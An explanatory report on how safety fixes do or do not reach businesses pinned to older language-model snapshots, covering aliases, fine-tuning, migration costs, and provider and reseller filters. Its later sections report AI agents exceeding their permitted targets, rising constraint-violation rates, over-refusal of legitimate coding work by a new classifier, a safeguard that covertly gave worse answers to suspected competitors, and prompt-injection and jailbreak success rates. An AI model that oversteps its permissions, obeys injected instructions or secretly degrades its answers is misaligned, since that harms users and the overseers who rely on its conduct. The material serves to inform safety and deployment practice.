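# Getting safety fixes to businesses that use older AI model snapshots

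## What does it mean for a business to be pinned to a model snapshot?

A business pins a model snapshot when it writes the name of one fixed release of an AI model into its software, which then keeps using that release until the business changes the name. The models here are language models, programs that generate text in reply to text. Most businesses that build on them don't have their own copy. They send text over the internet to the model's developer, or to a cloud company that sells access to it, and get a reply back. Since the model runs on another company's machines, that company could in principle replace it overnight. Pinning protects a business from this, but it also means that a fix for a flaw in the model may not reach the business automatically.

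### One request, from a shop to a model

A visitor to an online furniture shop might ask in its chat window whether she can return a sofa after assembling it. The shop's software sends her question, along with the shop's own instructions (be polite, follow the returns policy, do not promise refunds), to a provider, a company that develops models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. It does this through an API (application programming interface), a set of rules for how one program makes requests to another. The rules specify the address to write to, the fields to fill in and the form of the answer.

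The sample request in OpenAI's developer guide *Prompt engineering* has four fields: the name of a model, a setting for how much reasoning the model should do, the instructions, and the input, which for the shop would be the visitor's question. The name, a short string of characters such as gpt-5.5, determines which model produces the answer.

The provider's servers look up that name and pass the request to machines loaded with the right weights, the very large set of learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Developers set the weights during training, when computers adjust them repeatedly until the model's output comes close to what the developers want. To answer the visitor, the machines turn her question into numbers and use the weights to compute a reply, a word or part of a word at a time. The reply goes back to the shop's software, which shows it in the chat window.

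Some businesses buy from a reseller instead, a cloud or software company that sells access to a provider's model on its own platform, such as Microsoft Foundry or Amazon Bedrock. OpenAI's models joined Bedrock on 1 June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. Either the reseller or the model's provider may run the machines. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Microsoft Foundry among the platforms that Anthropic operates, whereas Amazon operates Bedrock and sets its own retirement dates for Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Google develops the Gemini models and also sells Claude through Google Cloud, in one version that Anthropic manages and another that Google manages.

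### Dated names, undated names and names that move

A snapshot is a release of a model whose weights the provider does not change afterward. OpenAI's reference page *GPT-5* lists two names for the model, gpt-5-2025-08-07 and gpt-5. The dated name refers to the snapshot, and a business that writes that name into its software is pinned to that snapshot.

The shorter name is an alias, a name that points to a snapshot. A business that used gpt-5 stayed on the August 2025 snapshot while OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, GPT-5.2 in December, GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 in April, because each newer model had its own name.

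This confuses people who run real products. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer whose company used gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07 for large volumes of classification work had received a retirement notice and asked whether switching to the undated gpt-5-mini would be a safe way to migrate. The reply was that the short name is only an alias for the dated model, so the switch would have changed nothing. An alias can also lag behind the newest snapshot in its own family. The reply included one developer's own list of where each alias led, in which gpt-4o pointed to the August 2024 snapshot, although OpenAI had released a newer GPT-4o snapshot that November.

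Anthropic describes the name claude-opus-4-5 as "the same model's ID without a date"; the dated form is claude-opus-4-5-20251101. The undated name is an alias, which Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* describes as a pointer to the most recent dated snapshot of that version. Anthropic lists only one snapshot of Opus 4.5, so the alias has always pointed to the same model. Both names will stop working on the same day in January 2027. Anthropic dropped dates from its names with the next generation, Claude 4.6, so claude-opus-4-6 is the full name of a snapshot rather than an alias. Anthropic calls it a "common misconception" that such names lead to the latest version.

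Some aliases do move. OpenAI introduced chat-latest on 5 May 2026 as a pointer to the model then running in ChatGPT, its consumer chatbot, and updated it on 28 May, 24 June, 6 August and 7 October. A shop that wrote chat-latest into its software in early May and changed nothing afterwards has had its model replaced four times. In *Chat Latest*, OpenAI recommends a different model for production, meaning live use with real customers. The page lists only the alias itself under available snapshots, with no dated versions, so a shop that disliked the August update could not return to an earlier version of chat-latest.

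With other moving aliases, businesses can return to the earlier version. In January 2026, OpenAI re-pointed the names gpt-realtime-mini and gpt-audio-mini to audio snapshots dated 15 December 2025, and gave the dated names of the October versions for anyone who still needed them. Google moves its aliases ending in "latest" with every new release, after two weeks' notice by email. It moved gemini-flash-latest to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May.

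A business on a moving alias gets each correction without doing anything. It also gets every other change in the new model, on a day the provider picks.

If a shop gets its model through a reseller, the pin may be in an account setting rather than in the shop's code. On Microsoft Foundry, a customer creates a deployment, which is a configured copy of a model in its own account, and chooses what happens when versions change. A standard deployment can move whenever a new default version appears, move only when its current version expires, or never move, in which case it stops working once the version retires. Microsoft also versions the model and the API separately, so the form of the request can stay the same while the weights change.

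### The promise behind a snapshot

Pinning is useful only if the provider does not change the snapshot. Microsoft makes the clearest promise, which covers models that are "generally available", meaning released for production. Their weights and APIs are fixed, and patches for security vulnerabilities in the runtime (the software that runs the model) do not affect outputs. Preview models are not covered, and their weights may change. Anthropic says it does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing name, and releases updated versions under new names. OpenAI describes the purpose of snapshots more than the mechanism, saying that they let a customer "lock in a specific version of the model" so that performance and behaviour stay consistent.

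Google writes that its stable models "usually don't change", which is the weakest wording of the four. On 8 October 2026 Google deprecated gemini-3.7-flash, eight weeks after releasing it, and announced that requests for it now went automatically to gemini-3.8-flash. It did the same with gemini-3.5-flash, sending those requests to gemini-3.6-flash. Google did not announce any change to the old weights, but the names no longer led to them, so a business that had named a specific stable model, as Google advises for production, was now using a different one.

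Even where the promise is firm, it doesn't cover the software around the weights. Anthropic mentions the router that directs requests, the safety classifiers (filters that check text for harmful content) and the sampling logic, which picks each next word from the candidates the model has scored. Updates to these occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour, even though the snapshot's name stays the same.

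OpenAI has made similar changes. In February 2026 it made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster and said the weights were unchanged. In March it fixed what it called a small bug in GPT-5.4's image encoder, the component that turns a picture into numbers the model can process, and told customers they didn't need to do anything. In September it made a bigger fix, to an image-encoding bug that had degraded how well GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna understood pictures, and recommended that customers who send images rerun their tests. OpenAI did not state whether either image fix changed any weights, but customers' results could change while the model name in their software stayed the same. So a provider can repair some things under an existing name, when the fault lies in how the model is run or how its input is prepared.

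To remove a fault in what the model has learned at its source, the provider has to retrain the model, which changes the weights. Suppose the furniture shop finds that its model gives in to insistent customers and confirms refunds that the policy rules out. That tendency comes from the weights as a whole, so an engineer cannot fix it by deleting a line of code. Releasing the retrained model under the old name would break the promise to keep the snapshot unchanged, so the provider releases it as a new snapshot or a new model, and the old snapshot normally keeps the flaw. Filters outside the model may catch some of the bad replies, and the shop can tighten its instructions, but it gets the correction itself only when somebody there changes the model name in its requests.

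This is unusual for software that runs on the provider's own servers. When a web-based email service fixes a bug, its users get the fix the next time they load the page, without having to agree to it. A provider could deliver new weights the same way, as OpenAI does with chat-latest, but it leaves pinned snapshots unchanged because customers want it to. OpenAI warns that even snapshots within one family can give different results for the same instructions, and it strongly recommends pinning a snapshot and running a set of tests before changing versions. After a change, the sofa answer that worked in March might be longer or blunter, or in a format the shop's software cannot read.

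### Fine-tuned models

Some businesses also have a snapshot trained further on their own data. The shop might supply several thousand old support conversations, each with a reply it was happy with. The provider then continues training from the snapshot's weights until the model answers more like the shop's best staff. Developers call the result a fine-tuned model and the original snapshot its base model.

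Fine-tuning adjusts the base model's existing weights, so a fine-tuned model will probably keep most of the base model's behavior, including flaws that the shop's training examples didn't address. The shop can't transfer its adjustments to a newer snapshot, because they are changes to one particular set of weights. Microsoft tells customers who move to a new model version that they must fine-tune again on that version before using it. To get a correction, a shop with a fine-tuned model therefore has to train and test again, as well as change the model name in its requests.

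Many OpenAI customers will soon be unable to do a new round of fine-tuning. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning service to new customers in May 2026, and its *Deprecations* sets 6 January 2027 as the date after which even active customers can't start new training. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until their base model is retired. GPT-4.1 nano, for instance, had the same retirement date as the models customers had fine-tuned from it. After January, customers can either keep a fine-tuned model with whatever flaws its base has or move to a newer model without their tuning.

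Microsoft lets customers keep using fine-tuned models after it retires the base model. It retired the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o for standard deployments on 31 March 2026 and moved those deployments to GPT-5.1, but customers with fine-tuned versions of the snapshot may run them until 1 October 2027, eighteen months longer. A count of who still runs the old snapshot by name would miss these customers, even though their models are based on its weights.

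### The comparison with aviation

Aviation has had a similar problem for much longer. Many airlines fly the same aircraft design, so every plane built to it has any defect in the design. The company that develops the fix has to get it to operators it does not control. Aviation authorities can issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to correct the unsafe condition.

Why would a business stay on an old snapshot once a safer one exists? Some fixes reach it anyway, through filters and monitors that run outside the weights. Which fixes are these, and what do they leave uncorrected? How much warning do providers and resellers give before they retire a snapshot, and do they tell customers what is wrong with it? OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT while businesses could still reach it through the API, which makes it a test case for several of these questions. How does an aviation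 directive get every operator to act, and does anything in AI law or in the providers' contracts work the same way? If the furniture shop's old snapshot causes harm after a better one was available, is the provider, the reseller or the shop responsible?

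## Why do businesses stay on old snapshots after safer ones appear?

A business that switches to a newer snapshot has to check that its product still works, and in some industries someone also has to approve the change. Price, habit and inattention also keep businesses on old snapshots. Some developers argue that staying is safer. The strength of that argument depends on how often newer models turn out worse, which several studies from 2025 and 2026 have measured.

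### Prompts and parsers written for one model

Developers write a prompt, the text sent to the model with each request, largely by trial and error with one model. Many products then pass the reply to a parser, code that expects an exact format and can fail on a reply that any person would understand.

Tursio sells software for searching company databases in ordinary language. In *Prompt Migration*, Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) ran Tursio's existing prompts, written for GPT-4-32k, on two later OpenAI models. All of the company's tests had passed on the old model, but only 98% passed on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. Both newer models misread a column called TIMES_LATE as a measure of time, and GPT-4.5-preview also added remarks such as "could not find", which the software could not interpret. Each question a user asks triggers 33 model calls on average, so if individual calls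 failed independently at a rate of 2%, about half of all questions would hit at least one failure.

Tursio rewrote its prompts with more explicit rules, and every test passed again on GPT-4.1. Its first migration took a couple of months, and later ones took a couple of weeks. Tursio had also moved early to GPT-4.5-preview, but in April 2025 OpenAI announced that it would retire that model in three months, so Tursio had to move again.

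When a business changes models, output format can cause more trouble than the old prompt. Verint, a company whose software supports customer-service staff, had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, report that the prompt written for Claude carried over surprisingly well. On Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, none of the versions the team adapted by hand or with automatic tools was clearly better than the original. But the team had to drop two of OpenAI's open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because they couldn't keep to XML, the labelled format that the product needs. Qwen3-32B kept to it only after the team put examples in the prompt.

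*When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) measures the work of switching models in lines of code. Kim searched GitHub, a website where developers store and share code, for recorded changes that moved a program off an old OpenAI, Anthropic or Google model. A program that only sends prompts typically needed six new lines across two files. One that lets the model use tools needed 63, one that searches a store of documents needed 155, and one with a fine-tuned model needed 693 across 14 files.

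### What changes when the model changes

A careful business runs regression tests, a fixed set of cases that it repeats before and after a change to find anything that stopped working. One run is usually enough for ordinary software, which mostly gives the same output for the same input. But a language model may answer the same question differently each time, so one changed answer is weak evidence that the change broke something.

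Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, addressed this by asking GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each of 900 public test questions 50 times, changing only the model name in the request. They counted a question as reliably worse if the newer model's success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and chance was an unlikely cause according to a statistical test. As a check, they randomly shuffled the version labels 1,000 times, and the same procedure flagged no questions.

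| Upgrade | Type of question | Change in average score (points) | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

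Every upgrade made the model reliably worse on some questions, even when it raised the average score. The shares probably overstate the change a business would see on routine work, because Xu and Wu chose question sets on which the models had mixed results and passed over easier ones. The 3.9-point fall in the last row of the table matters most to businesses whose software parses the replies, because it shrank to 0.04 points under a looser scoring rule that ignored differences in surface formatting. A person reading the replies might not notice the change.

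Concern about this goes back at least to 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared two snapshots of OpenAI's GPT models task by task. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) covers requirements that prompts leave out, using three snapshots of GPT-4o and three versions of Meta's Llama. In 22.9% of cases, performance got worse after an update, and it dropped sharply almost twice as often on unstated requirements as on stated ones. The August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May one to write answers that a reader could skim, and 14% less likely to mention customer support information. The furniture shop may never have told its model to give the support number, because the old model always did.

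A business also cannot rely on somebody else's test, because the effect of changing models can depend on the prompt. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) compared successive models' grades of how well a passage answers a search query with human grades. With one prompt, moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini cut exact agreement from 55.8% to 35.6%. With another prompt on the same data, agreement rose from 39.0% to 45.1%.

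Each business has to build its own tests, which takes labour. At Verint, three people graded 146 answers by hand just to find out how far they could trust automatic graders. The best automatic grader still accepted about 38% of the wrong answers on Verint's own test set, though the sample was small and the margin of error wide. Casey and colleagues say that a forced model change happens roughly every twelve months and affects every product built on the old model. Verint has more than a dozen such products.

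### Approval, price and familiar behaviour

When a hospital or bank validates an AI tool, it does so with a particular snapshot, so the validation doesn't cover the new model after a switch. For this reason, *Model Upgrade and Migration Strategy for Microsoft Foundry* (Nagvekar, 2026), a post on a Microsoft blog, sorts applications by risk. It recommends Microsoft's two automatic upgrade settings for low-risk and important applications, but only manual upgrades, after explicit certification, for high-risk or regulated ones. If companies follow this advice, the applications in which a flaw could do the most harm have to wait for someone to approve the fix. *Microsoft Foundry details six-phase process for migrating LLM models* (The AI Wire, 2026), a summary of a later Microsoft post, adds that mandatory human review can stall regulated work at this stage.

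Neither post names a hospital or bank that stayed on an old snapshot. The closest documented case is Verint, which tested only models that had passed its internal checks on training bias, privacy, compliance, licensing and where the data would be processed. Those checks and hosting costs ruled out many models before Verint evaluated any of their answers.

Verint also reports that price affected which model it chose to replace Claude 3 Haiku, though price did not keep it on the old snapshot. Claude Haiku 4.5, the newer model in the same line, gave the most correct answers of the final candidates. But it was in a higher price tier, and Verint could get it in only one of the four regions it listed outside the United States. The company instead moved to Qwen3-32B, which was cheaper than the old model, and used Nova 2 Lite where it needed to process files.

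Some people want to keep an old model because they prefer its style. One thread on OpenAI's developer forum, still active in November 2026, is a request to keep two speech models because "familiar voices matter", and another developer fears that retiring gpt-image-1 will change a game's visual identity. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on the same forum about the 2026 retirements, one participant describes GPT-5.1 as "a proven assistant behavior that newer models have not fully preserved". Users of GPT-4o made the same complaint when OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT. Others in the thread had a more practical reason, saying they still needed the older snapshot of a speech model because the newer one did not follow instructions properly. Forum posts come from people upset enough to write, and nobody has counted how many businesses share these views.

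### Inattention, and how many still use old models

Many businesses stay on old snapshots without deciding to. In 94% of the migrations that Kim examined file by file, developers had written the model's name into the source code, where it is easy to forget. An estimated 82% of moves away from retired models came after the retirement date. The median move came 39 days after retirement and 158 days after the provider's announcement. Not all of these programs had broken. Reviewers who read a sample of the late migrations classed 40% as repairs to a live product and 45% as planned changes that mentioned no breakage. Some developers learned of the retirement only from an error message. Others missed even that because their software hid the error, as in one program that identified breeds and began answering "Golden Retriever" every time.

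Kim's data come only from public code commits whose messages name the old model. They leave out private company code, abandoned projects, and developers who switched without saying so. Popular projects were no quicker to switch than obscure ones, which suggests that the pattern extends beyond hobbyists.

Usage data also suggest that businesses stay on older models. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* draws on records from more than a thousand customers of Datadog, which sells software for monitoring other software. In March 2026, 22% of the organisations in its data were using GPT-4o, which OpenAI had first released almost two years earlier. About the same share were using the newly released GPT-5.4, and GPT-4o was still the most common model in the request records that Datadog examined. Datadog reports GPT-4o as a single model, so the 22% doesn't show how many organisations were on its older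 snapshots. The figure also counts each organisation once, however many requests it sends. Datadog notes that its customers take software performance more seriously than most. The data leave out small firms that don't monitor their software, and those firms may well be slower to switch models.

For open-weight models, *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studied a sample of requests made in the last quarter of 2025 through AI Ping, a service that compares and routes between model hosts. DeepSeek-V3 and R1, counted together, had the largest share of the demand shown, at 32%, ahead of the newer DeepSeek-V3.2. The sample covers only one service, and demand in a single period cannot show whether existing customers stayed on the old version or new ones chose it.

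Two studies of the wider AI market help explain why businesses stay on old snapshots. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed 100 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of traffic through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers. It found that some groups of early users stayed with a model far longer than later users did. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) used data from OpenRouter and Microsoft Azure, and found that the leading models change often but most firms concentrate their use on one. Neither study uses data from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which can see how many requests each of their snapshots receives.

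### A careful migration, step by step

Microsoft publishes instructions for changing models, and some of the steps have known times on its platform. Nagvekar tells companies to start by recording each application with its owner, model version, upgrade setting and fallback. They then build a test set for each application from typical requests, odd cases and safety-sensitive inputs, and set the pass mark in advance. The furniture shop's test set might be two hundred old questions, some of them from customers pressing for a refund the policy rules out. Nagvekar does not say how long a test set takes to build. Tursio drew its 110 test questions from hundreds of real workloads and still had to inspect them by hand.

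The shop next creates a second deployment with the new model and runs the test set on both. If replies fail, the shop edits the prompt and runs the set again. It can save effort by following Verint, which dropped models that broke the output format before checking correctness, and checked style last. On its Global Standard service, Microsoft makes the official replacement available about 90 days before the old version retires. The gap is about 30 days in regions where customers rent reserved capacity and, according to The AI Wire, roughly two weeks in the standard regional service.

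After that, the new model answers a small share of real customers while the old one answers the rest, which engineers call a canary release. Nagvekar recommends it because test sets cannot represent everything that happens in live use, but doesn't say what share of customers to include or how long to run it. In Microsoft's worked example, as The AI Wire retells it, a fictional retailer with a shopping assistant runs a canary release and finds slow responses that earlier tests had missed. It goes back to GPT-4o mini for its live product pages and keeps the new model for text that it prepares in advance.

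The full switch is the quick part of a migration, because Microsoft can move a customer's reserved capacity to the new version within 20 to 30 minutes without downtime. The shop should keep the old deployment running for a while so that it can send traffic back, but it can do so only until the retirement date, which Microsoft does not extend. A business that begins when the official replacement appears has at most about 90 days for the whole migration, and Tursio's first migration would have taken most of that time.

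Few developers seem to work this way. In Kim's data, only 4.5% of commit messages mention an evaluation or a regression suite, and 11% of code changes add a line that tests anything.

### Is pinning a safety practice?

Microsoft's *Design to support foundation model life cycles* tells customers to pin each prompt to the model version they tested it with, and to turn off automatic upgrades in production. This is stricter than Nagvekar's advice, which allows automatic upgrades for low-risk applications. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) also recommends pinning, because an update may break something that nobody notices until users complain. The same argument applies to safety, since a business has learned how its current model fails and written instructions to work around those failures, but doesn't yet know how the next model fails.

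On several tests, newer models were not safer than the ones before them, which strengthens the case for staying on an old snapshot. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), since updated with newer models, tests whether agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, break the constraints set for them. GPT-5.1 did so at a rate of 6.3% and GPT-5.5 at 21.2% on the same scenarios. The rate for xAI's Grok models rose by 22.8 percentage points. The rate for Claude Opus fell from 1.3% to zero between versions 4.5 and 4.7, a change small enough to be chance.

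Other studies measure how often attempts to get harmful replies from a model succeed. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which covers eight releases that accept images and text, the success rate rose by 8% for GPT models and 10% for Claude models between two rounds of testing, although Claude's replies remained the least harmful overall. The rate fell for the other two families, Pixtral and Qwen. GPT's rise came from requests that included images, and the newer GPT models did slightly better on text alone. That upgrade would therefore have made a shop's text-only chatbot slightly safer, but it might have made one that accepts customers' photographs less safe. According to *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), the rate in Google's open-weight Gemma family rose from 19.0% to 33.7% between the second and third generations, then fell to 12.3% in the fourth.

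Code that models write shows a similar pattern. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) tracks the gap between how often such code works and how often it is also secure. In three Chinese model families, the gap widened in the middle versions before it narrowed, so comparing only the first and latest models would have missed the widening. In aviation, an Airbus A320 software update similarly introduced a fault.

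Despite these reasons to stay, there is a good case for moving to a newer snapshot. A trick that gets past a pinned snapshot will still work on it months later unless a filter outside the model catches it, and people share such tricks. A provider that describes what its new model fixes also tells attackers where the old one is weak. In *JailMeter* (2026), a comparison of attack methods, success rates mostly fall from older to newer models, most clearly within one family.

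Attackers can already exploit an old snapshot's flaws, whereas a regression in the new model might not exist, and the shop can test for it. Pinning is therefore a reasonable precaution while the shop runs those tests, which need to include safety cases as well as the sofa questions. It is much less useful to a business that pinned a snapshot in 2024 and has not run a test since. There are probably many such businesses, judging by how rarely developers mention testing in Kim's data.

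## Which safety fixes reach a pinned snapshot, and which do not?

A business that has pinned a model snapshot automatically gets a safety fix only if someone makes the fix outside the weights, on the servers that handle the business's requests. Providers can respond to a flaw by retraining the model, putting a filter around it, rewriting the instructions in their own apps, or moving an alias to a newer snapshot. Of these, only the filter affects a pinned snapshot. The business can also protect itself by changing its own prompts, filters and permissions.

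### What a pinned business misses when the provider retrains

A pinned business has to migrate to get a fix made through retraining, and how much it misses until then varies a good deal. Providers publish a system card for most major models, which reports how the model did in testing, and many cards compare the model with its predecessor.

The clearest comparisons concern prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's results on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against its successor, Opus 5. With a single attempt, the rates were 0.5% and 0.2%. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 20.8% of the time against OpenAI's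 GPT-5.5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other GPT-5.6 variants were less robust than Sol. On this test, a business using GPT-5.5 would have gained almost nothing by upgrading to Sol and far more by switching to Claude Opus 4.8.

Some tests no longer distinguish newer models from older ones. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. But VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that no attack succeeded against the older Opus 4.8 in 129 environments either, with safeguards on and its reasoning mode off.

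The gap can be much wider when a model acts on its own. OpenAI gave two models difficult or impossible tasks and counted how often they went beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards, so customers would probably have seen a lower rate. Still, a business that relies on the model itself to stay within its permissions has a strong reason to switch to the newer one.

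Other comparisons are mixed. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refuses more legitimate ones. Sonnet 5 resists misuse better overall, with a few minor regressions. For example, harmful instructions from the business itself can steer it more easily.

Apart from Gray Swan's benchmark, these are the providers' own tests of their products. The scores may also not be for the exact snapshot a business has pinned. OpenAI says in its GPT-5.6 card that it takes comparison scores from the latest versions of its older models, so they can differ slightly from the scores it published at launch.

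A business pinned to an older snapshot may wait months for a correction. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, so a flaw fixed in one release could have lasted two months or more before customers had a corrected model to migrate to. Migrating would then take more time.

### Filters on the host's servers

A service-level safeguard checks text going into or out of the model, or looks for suspicious patterns afterwards. The host can update it without changing the model's weights.

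Anthropic added a safety fix to Claude Fable 5 without changing the model's name. It released the model on 9 June 2026. After Amazon researchers reported a way past its safeguards, the US government applied export controls on 12 June and Anthropic suspended access for all users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company then trained a new classifier to recognise the reported behaviour, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Access returned 19 days later, on 1 July, but that time included work with the government, so the classifier may have taken less. Because the model name stayed the same, businesses that had written it into their software got the fix without changing their code.

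The new classifier's side effects also reached the pinned snapshot. The classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic's server-side fallback feature doesn't work on Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft Foundry, so businesses on those platforms have to build the rerouting into their own software.

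Filters can help an old model as much as a new one. Anthropic measured this in its browser extension, which lets Claude read and act on web pages. An automated attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Model alone | Earlier safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8 | 10.7 | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8 | 10.8 | 1.9 |
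| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0 | 11.1 | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 1.4 |

Without safeguards, Sonnet 4.5 was no harder to attack than Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had released about four months earlier. The improved safeguards cut the attack success rate for both models by about four-fifths. Attacks on Sonnet 4 with those safeguards succeeded a quarter as often as attacks on Opus 4.5 without any. For this kind of attack, a business using Sonnet 4 would have gained more from adding the safeguards than from upgrading to the newest model without them.

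Anthropic took these measurements in its own product, so a business that builds its own browsing agent on the API can't assume it has the same protection. VentureBeat reports figures from a later test, which are not comparable with those in the table. Without safeguards, 31.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded, compared with 0.5% with them. The rate without safeguards was 50.7% for Sonnet 4.6, but Sonnet is a smaller line than Opus, so age explains only part of the difference.

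### Which snapshots a filter covers

A host can place the same filter around every snapshot it serves, but it often limits the filter to recent models. OpenAI introduced checks for dangerous biological and chemical requests with GPT-5, and describes them as applying to GPT-5 requests. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company applies additional automated safeguards to API models it rates High or Critical for cybersecurity. In September 2026, it released GPT-6 Astra with monitoring for signs of misalignment while the model works as an agent, and it announced this monitoring only for Astra. By OpenAI's descriptions, a business pinned to GPT-4.1 gets none of these protections.

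The limit is sensible because some dangers grow with a model's skill, and a model that is poor at hacking needs less watching. But older models can pose some of the same dangers as newer ones. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic found that every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit in Amazon's report. Anthropic considered the behaviour routine defensive work and described the new classifier as a safeguard for Fable 5.

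Work to reduce false alarms also concentrates on newer models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lets approved security professionals have cyber safeguards loosened for their work. Until October 2026 it covered Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. It now offers three levels of access, starting with Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. This gives a security firm on an older snapshot a reason to migrate apart from any difference in the model weights.

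A customer usually notices a filter when it blocks something. If a company's requests repeatedly score as high-risk under OpenAI's GPT-5 checks, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, OpenAI cuts off the company's access to GPT-5. The company can attach an identifier to each of its users so that OpenAI blocks the user and not the whole company, though OpenAI cannot currently unblock an individual. Milder checks appear as a delay, because a reply continues only once the check has found it safe to provide, according to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*.

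Some filters are harder to see. According to LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash*, Fable 5 launched with a safeguard that deliberately gave worse answers, without warning, to people it identified as likely builders of competing models. Anthropic made the safeguard visible after protests. LeoDex is a small news site, but a host could do this because it controls everything around the model.

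Service-level safeguards would not help with the shop's refund problem, because they are designed to catch harms that are much the same for every customer, such as help with weapons or attacks on computers. A message confirming a refund looks harmless, and a filter could flag it as a mistake only if it had access to the shop's returns policy. If a flaw in an old snapshot is too serious for a filter to contain, the host's last resort is to retire the snapshot early, as Microsoft reserves the right to do for models with security or compliance problems.

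### Why a filter may be missing at a reseller

A filter protects only the requests that pass through the machines it runs on. If a provider updates a classifier on its own servers, a reseller's customers benefit only if the provider also runs the reseller's service or the reseller installs the update. Anthropic restored Fable 5 first on its own platforms and promised to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds "as quickly as possible".

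Which company runs the filters differs from cloud to cloud, and sometimes within one. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* describes a service that runs on infrastructure that Amazon Web Services (AWS) manages and Anthropic's staff cannot access. AWS customers can also buy Claude through Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, where AWS handles logins and billing but Anthropic operates the model. Two businesses could therefore pay for the same Claude model through AWS and have different companies running the filters.

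On Bedrock, AWS does its own monitoring. In an earlier version of *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS wrote that it "may" run classifiers on its own and other companies' models, with no human review, and that it might share classifier metrics, but not the text, with the provider. The newer version, in the guide to AWS's European cloud, still uses "may" for the general checks but adds firmer terms for particular models. AWS keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for up to 30 days so that automated systems can search it for abuse, and its staff may review what the classifiers flag. For most OpenAI models, it keeps only the flagged traffic. AWS lists no older Claude models under these terms, so a business pinned to Claude Opus 4.6 has only the general wording to rely on. AWS doesn't share the stored text with providers, so Anthropic cannot search it for new kinds of misuse.

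In Microsoft Foundry, by contrast, both Microsoft and Anthropic describe the filtering for Claude as Anthropic's. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes two hosting options. Under both, Anthropic operates the service, even when it runs on Microsoft's machines, and Anthropic's safety systems flag content for Anthropic to review. Microsoft says flagged content leaves its cloud for Anthropic, whereas Anthropic says it keeps that content on Microsoft's infrastructure.

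Microsoft also applies its own default safety filters to all Foundry models except audio ones. They cover hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm, protected material and prompt injection by users. It is unclear whether they also run on Claude, since Anthropic's guide mentions only Anthropic's own systems. For OpenAI's models on Foundry, the filters should help pinned customers, because Microsoft attaches them to the customer's deployment and they don't depend on the snapshot inside it. But customers can weaken the filters for each deployment, and on some endpoints (the addresses at which a host serves a model) they can switch filtering off. For OpenAI's models, only what Microsoft calls managed customers may apply for full control, and Microsoft isn't accepting new managed customers.

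Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes a classifier that blocks requests containing suspected images of child sexual abuse. Google runs it for all the Claude models it hosts, including old ones, but it checks only images in the request, not the model's replies. It is separate from the filters that Google says are "shipped directly with Anthropic's models". So some of a provider's filters come with the model, and a business needs to ask its reseller which ones.

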